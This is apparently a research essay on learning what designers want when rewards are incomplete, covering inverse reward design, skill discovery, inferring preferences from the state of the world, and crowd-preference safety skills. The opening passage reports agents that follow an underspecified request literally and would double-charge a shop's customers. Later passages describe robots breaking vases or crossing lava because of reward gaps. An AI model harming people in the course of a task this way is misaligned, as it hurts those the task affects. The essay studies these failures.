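*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tests how well agents avoid this. In its main example, an online shop's payments keep timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries each payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

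The researchers built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The user's first request covered at most two of them. Given only this request, eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when given a complete specification. Telling models to treat the request as evidence rather than a complete specification raised their scores by 16 to 34 points. Most of the remaining failures came from poor use of evidence. Some agents never opened the relevant record, while others fixed the reported case but missed the general rule behind it.

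These agents don't calculate probabilities over rewards, and their tasks differ from those in IRD in two ways. The user doesn't know all the requirements, even implicitly, so the agent can't learn them all by asking. But the missing information is always somewhere in the project, whereas Alice's robot couldn't have learned about lava from anything on its training map.

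## Can skill discovery and inverse reward design work together?

Skill discovery with DIAYN teaches an agent many behaviours but gives it no information about which of them anyone wants. IRD gives an agent some of that information but teaches it no behaviour, because it relies on a planner to choose actions under each candidate reward.

| | Skill discovery | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | An environment, features for telling skills apart, a number of skills | A written reward, the environment they wrote it for, a set of candidate rewards |
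| What comes out | A set of policies | A probability for each candidate true reward |
| Main cost | Long practice | A planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written |
| How it fails | Skills differ in ways nobody cares about, or do harm | The agent is too cautious, or the true reward isn't among the candidates |

An agent could practise without a reward and then use IRD to decide what to do with its skills. But the designer would still have to write a reward for IRD to start from, which reward-free training is meant to avoid.

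### Without a proxy, IRD has nothing to invert

A proxy reward changes the probabilities an IRD agent assigns to different true rewards because the designer would be more likely to write that proxy under some true rewards than under others. If she writes no proxy, the agent doesn't get this evidence, and its probabilities stay the same.

One might try using DIAYN's pseudo-reward as the proxy, since the designer did give the agent that. But she would have chosen DIAYN whether she wanted a robot to fetch parcels or sweep floors. If the probability of choosing it is the same number *c* under every candidate true reward *w*, then

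$$P(w\mid \text{DIAYN})=\frac{c\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'}c\,P(w')}=P(w)$$

An agent that ignored this and applied the usual IRD formula to the pseudo-reward would conclude that the designer values distinguishable behaviour for its own sake, including behaviour that breaks vases.

Alice's written reward left out lava, but it lowered the probability that she likes grass from 33% to 6%. If she had trained her robot without a reward, that probability would have stayed at 33%. Reward-free training therefore removes a faulty source of evidence about what Alice wants without replacing it. With more practice, the robot would better predict what happens when it drives over grass, but it would not better estimate whether Alice minds.

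### Other choices that carry evidence

People make many choices that depend on what they want, and a written reward is only one of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a common way to learn from all of them. The robot needs to know the set *C* of options the person chose from, and a grounding function ψ, which turns each option into robot behaviour. It then assumes that people tend to choose options whose behaviour scores well under their true reward *r*:

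$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

As in IRD, β measures how reliably people choose well. IRD is the special case in which the options are proxy rewards and ψ gives the behaviour each one produces in training. Someone who switches a robot off also chooses between letting it finish what it was doing and having it stand still from then on, so pressing the switch is evidence that standing still was better.

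A robot can combine different kinds of evidence about the reward by multiplying their probabilities. In tests with several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were once the robot had a rough estimate of the reward.

Often nobody tells the robot what options a person had, and a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong reward. For example, if its owner didn't switch it off because she was out of the room, the robot might take this as approval.

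Jeon and colleagues also suggest that an agent could learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses to give. By this reasoning, a designer's choice to train without a reward could be evidence about the goal, if designers made that choice more often for some goals than for others. For example, they might write a reward for reaching a place but not for doing a backflip, which is harder to put into a formula. This evidence would be weak, and it would not help the agent work out whether to avoid lava.

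### What an unbroken vase shows

A robot can also learn from the state of a room that people have been using. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers everything a person might have done to produce the state *s*₀ that the robot finds:

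$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta)$$

It then looks for the reward weights θ that make this state most likely.

Suppose Alice has crossed a room three times, and half of her equally short routes go through a vase. If she doesn't mind breaking it, the chance that it is still whole is 1 in 8. If she does mind, it is almost certainly whole. A robot that started at 50% and found the vase whole would be about 89% sure that she minds. But if none of her routes went near the vase, it would be whole in either case, and the robot would learn nothing.

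Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small gridworlds with a simulated Alice. They added the inferred reward to a written reward that was usually incomplete, and compared the result with two methods that penalise side effects. The table shows which robots behaved as intended.

| Robot | Vase in the way | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, complete reward | Batteries, incomplete reward | Vase far from Alice's route |
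|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward only | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for any change | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Penalty for making states harder to reach | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| RLSP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that penalised all change broke the moving train to keep it in one place. In the battery test, Alice had already used one battery to keep the train running, so RLSP inferred that she would accept the use of another. The penalties treated using another battery as a side effect and discouraged it.

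The apple test comes closest to reward-free training, because the written reward was zero everywhere. The robot found two apples in a basket, knew the basket had been empty, and inferred that it should pick more. Evidence like this can therefore partly replace a proxy reward, at least in a gridworld where the researchers gave the robot the relevant features and told it how that world works.

RLSP broke the distant vase when it was given Alice's starting position. When it considered every possible starting position, some of the routes it simulated went through the vase, so it learned to avoid the vase. The method also depends on how long Alice is assumed to have been there. For example, if she has picked two apples in an assumed 100 steps, that suggests she doesn't care much for apples.

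These results don't transfer easily to skill discovery in a simulator, because nobody has been living in the simulated environment. A physical robot could use the method at home, but it should record the state of the room before it starts practising. Otherwise it might treat damage it caused as evidence of what the owner likes.

Shah and colleagues suggested that unsupervised skill learning could help extend their idea to realistic settings by giving the robot explored states to compare with the one it observes. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained neural networks to simulate backwards from an observed state. They did use skill discovery to create a test, running DADS on the half-cheetah, keeping the two skills that weren't some form of running, and giving their method states from each. From a single state, it learned to balance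 on the front leg fairly well, though it sometimes fell. Jumping was harder, and the method imitated it closely only when given 50 states.

Lindner and colleagues judged these imitations by watching videos, because the skills had no reward function to score them. Running backwards does have one, and an agent rewarded simply for resembling one observed state scored 12,443 on it, compared with 5,730 for their method. But that simpler approach reproduced neither skill. The experiment shows that a state can reveal which behaviour produced it, but not that anyone wanted the behaviour, since DADS had produced it without a task.

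### Could the designer's setup count as evidence?

Even in reward-free training, a designer chooses the environment where the agent practices and the features that distinguish its skills. Jeon and colleagues don't list either choice as a type of feedback, but their recipe suggests how a robot might learn from both.

Suppose a designer can give the discriminator either a robot's position or its posture. The robot learns to go north and to go south if she chooses position, and to stand tall and to crouch, without going anywhere, if she chooses posture. She wants the robot either in the north, in the south, or standing tall. Her true reward is 2 for what she wants, −2 for its opposite and 0 for anything else, and she chooses position.

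If ψ averages over the skills that each choice produces, the robot learns nothing, because every average is 0. To learn anything, it has to assume that she will later pick the best skill for her purpose. If she wants the robot in the north, position is worth 2 and posture 0, so with β = 1 she chooses position with probability 0.88. If she wants it to stand tall, she chooses position with probability 0.12. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the three goals and she chooses position. It ends with 47% for north, 47% for south and 6% for standing tall, so it has learned that she probably cares where it goes, but not whether she prefers north or south.

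A real designer may choose features for reasons unrelated to what she wants. Park and colleagues coloured the floor to help METRA, not because they cared about colours. The training environment is even more ambiguous about what she wants. A designer who puts hurdles on a track probably wants the robot to jump. But if the track has no lava, she may have forgotten about lava, expected the robot never to meet it, or thought it too dangerous for practice. IRD avoids this problem by using the environment only to interpret the proxy, not as separate evidence of her goals.

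### Choosing between skills

Eysenbach and colleagues suggested that people could select among learned skills, but didn't test this. In a simple version, the robot would run whichever skill the person picks. If the robot also treats the pick as a reward-rational choice, it can infer a distribution over true rewards and use that distribution in other environments.

Skills are convenient options for such questions because the robot has already learned them. If a question offers two skills, the robot only has to run each one, record its features and add up two terms, without solving any new planning problems.

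In an invented example, a robot has two skills that both end on the right of a room. One goes round a vase in nine steps, and the other goes through it in five. Each step has a reward of −1, and the robot isn't sure whether breaking the vase has a reward of 0 or −10. It shows a person both skills, and she picks the detour. In the table, β is 1 and the two candidate rewards for breaking the vase start out equally likely.

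| Cost of a broken vase | Round the vase | Through the vase | Chance of picking the detour | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −5 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | −9 | −15 | 1.00 | 98% |

If she never makes mistakes, her choice rules out the first candidate, along with any other penalty below 4. Penalties of 5 and 500 would both remain possible, so the robot could next offer a longer detour.

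DIAYN can reward a robot for learning to break a vase. That is a serious fault in a real room, but it could be useful in a simulator, because a clip of the breakage would remind the designer of something she had forgotten to specify. But if the robot practised where there was no lava, no clip would remind her to account for lava.

The closest tests used options other than learned skills. Mindermann and colleagues asked simulated users to choose between proxy rewards, and saved time by computing in advance how the agent would behave under each of 100 proxies. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a method that draws its questions from existing recordings of behaviour, learns a distribution over rewards from the answers, and then trains a policy without collecting more data. The paper found that even a trivial reward function led to good performance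 on many standard benchmarks for learning from recorded behaviour. A test that uses skills as questions would therefore need tasks on which a wrong reward leads to visibly worse performance.

### When nobody offers the right behaviour

A set of skills may not include what the person wants, just as the half-cheetah's skills did not include a handstand. In the three-room example, the agent might have learned only "go left" and "go right" when the person wants it to wait in the middle.

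The agent considers three candidates for the true reward, each of which pays 1 per step in a different room. It asks her to choose between its two skills. She wants the agent in the middle room, but each skill spends only 20% of its discounted time there, so she finds them equally bad and picks "go left" at random. With β = 5, the agent now assigns a probability of 66% to the left room, 33% to the middle and 1% to the right, so the candidate it considers most likely is wrong.

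If the agent asks again and she happens to pick "go right", the probability of the middle room rises to 88%, because only someone who doesn't care about the difference is likely to give both answers. The agent can learn this way that she wants something none of its skills provides, but it would still have to train a new policy to do it. If she always broke the tie by picking the first clip, the agent would assign a higher probability to the wrong room. If the middle room weren't among the candidates, it would treat her two answers as a mistake.

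Letting her answer "neither" would help. The agent would have to interpret that as a choice too, perhaps by assuming she prefers standing still to both skills.

### Passing the uncertainty to a behavioural foundation model

A behavioural foundation model could fill such gaps by returning a policy for each candidate reward instead of choosing from a fixed set of policies. It could also avoid solving a new planning problem for each candidate, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as a bottleneck in IRD.

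Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, tested part of this idea. Their agent keeps a distribution over task vectors, the codes that describe a reward in terms of the model's features. At each step it acts, receives a reward and updates the distribution. The model predicts the successor features ψ(s,z), which are the discounted features the agent can expect from state *s* if it runs policy *z* (a different use of ψ from Jeon and colleagues'). Multiplying them by a candidate vector *w* gives the policy's value under that candidate. The agent chooses

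$$z=\arg\max_{z}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal C}\;w^\top\psi(s,z)$$

where 𝒞 contains the vectors that remain plausible. In simulated control tasks, the agent identified the task in a handful of episodes. It eventually did as well as or better than the usual method, which needs far more states labelled with rewards.

This rule is optimistic because it assumes the best plausible reward. Optimism helps the agent learn quickly when the worst result of a mistake is a low score. On Alice's map, though, the rule would send the robot across the lava to find out whether lava is harmless. Replacing the second "max" with "min", which is so far only a proposal, would give a cautious rule like IRD's that the model could evaluate just as quickly.

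The source of the rewards also matters. Rupf and colleagues assume that every step comes with a reward. If those rewards come from a function the designer wrote, the agent becomes more and more certain of that proxy, including its mistakes. An IRD posterior would instead keep reward functions that fit the training environment equally well but differ elsewhere.

Even a good posterior could lose information when its candidate rewards are converted into task vectors. In the earlier example, the model's only feature was left or right, so every penalty for a broken vase produced the same task vector. Candidate rewards that differed only in that penalty would become identical, and even a cautious agent couldn't distinguish them.

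People's comparisons are another possible source of evidence. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) learned successor-measure representations from data without rewards, then used pairwise preferences to search for a suitable behaviour and fine-tune it. Their method needed fewer preferences than earlier methods that also used fixed data. This is good evidence that reward-free training can reduce the amount of human feedback needed, but they did not test whether an agent plans safely while unsure of the reward.

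### Learning skills from a crowd

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* tests a related combination in which the skills themselves come from preferences. It assumes that people want different things but share some rules about safety:

$$r(s,a,\text{user})=r_{\text{user}}(s,a)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

The shared part is a large penalty for unsafe actions. If this penalty outweighs any difference in personal goals, everyone prefers every safe recording to every unsafe one.

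The method groups people's comparisons by inferring a code for each person's goal, and learns a skill for each code. A second policy then learns a new task by choosing among the skills, using only a task reward that ignores safety. The skills should all respect the shared rules already, so combining them should be safe too. The paper proves this for the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and skills that are each optimal for the preferences they represent.

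The experiments used six simulated environments with tasks such as reaching a target while avoiding unsafe areas. The table shows averages. A task reward of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 matches an agent with access to the true safety reward. A safety cost of 1 matches an agent trained on the task reward alone.

| Agent | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Has the true safety reward | 1.00 | 0.01 |
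| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a single reward learned from everyone, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills from preferences, via a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills from preferences, learned directly | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills removed nearly all the unsafe behaviour and reduced task performance slightly. But in the Reach environment, the version with a learned reward was less safe than the single reward learned from everyone, with a cost of 0.17 compared with 0.10.

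The advantage was clearer when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others. A single learned reward then favours that group's goals as well as the shared rules, which interferes with a new task. Performance with the single reward fell by at least 0.1 on average, while the skill-based methods lost less than 0.02.

A small language-model-style test gave a similar result. An agent chose between pairs of responses, some of them harmful. Learning from the task reward alone gave a task score of 0.95 and a safety cost of 0.24. Using skills learned from preferences reduced the safety cost to 0.00, but also reduced the task score to 0.75.

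This is the best evidence so far that skills can make up for something missing from a written reward. However, these skills aren't reward-free, and a program generated the preferences using reward functions that included the safety penalty. When the researchers flipped some of the preferences at random, safety got worse while task performance barely changed, so someone watching only the task score might not notice the drop in safety. As with other comparisons, the skills can't reflect a dislike of anything the recordings don't show.
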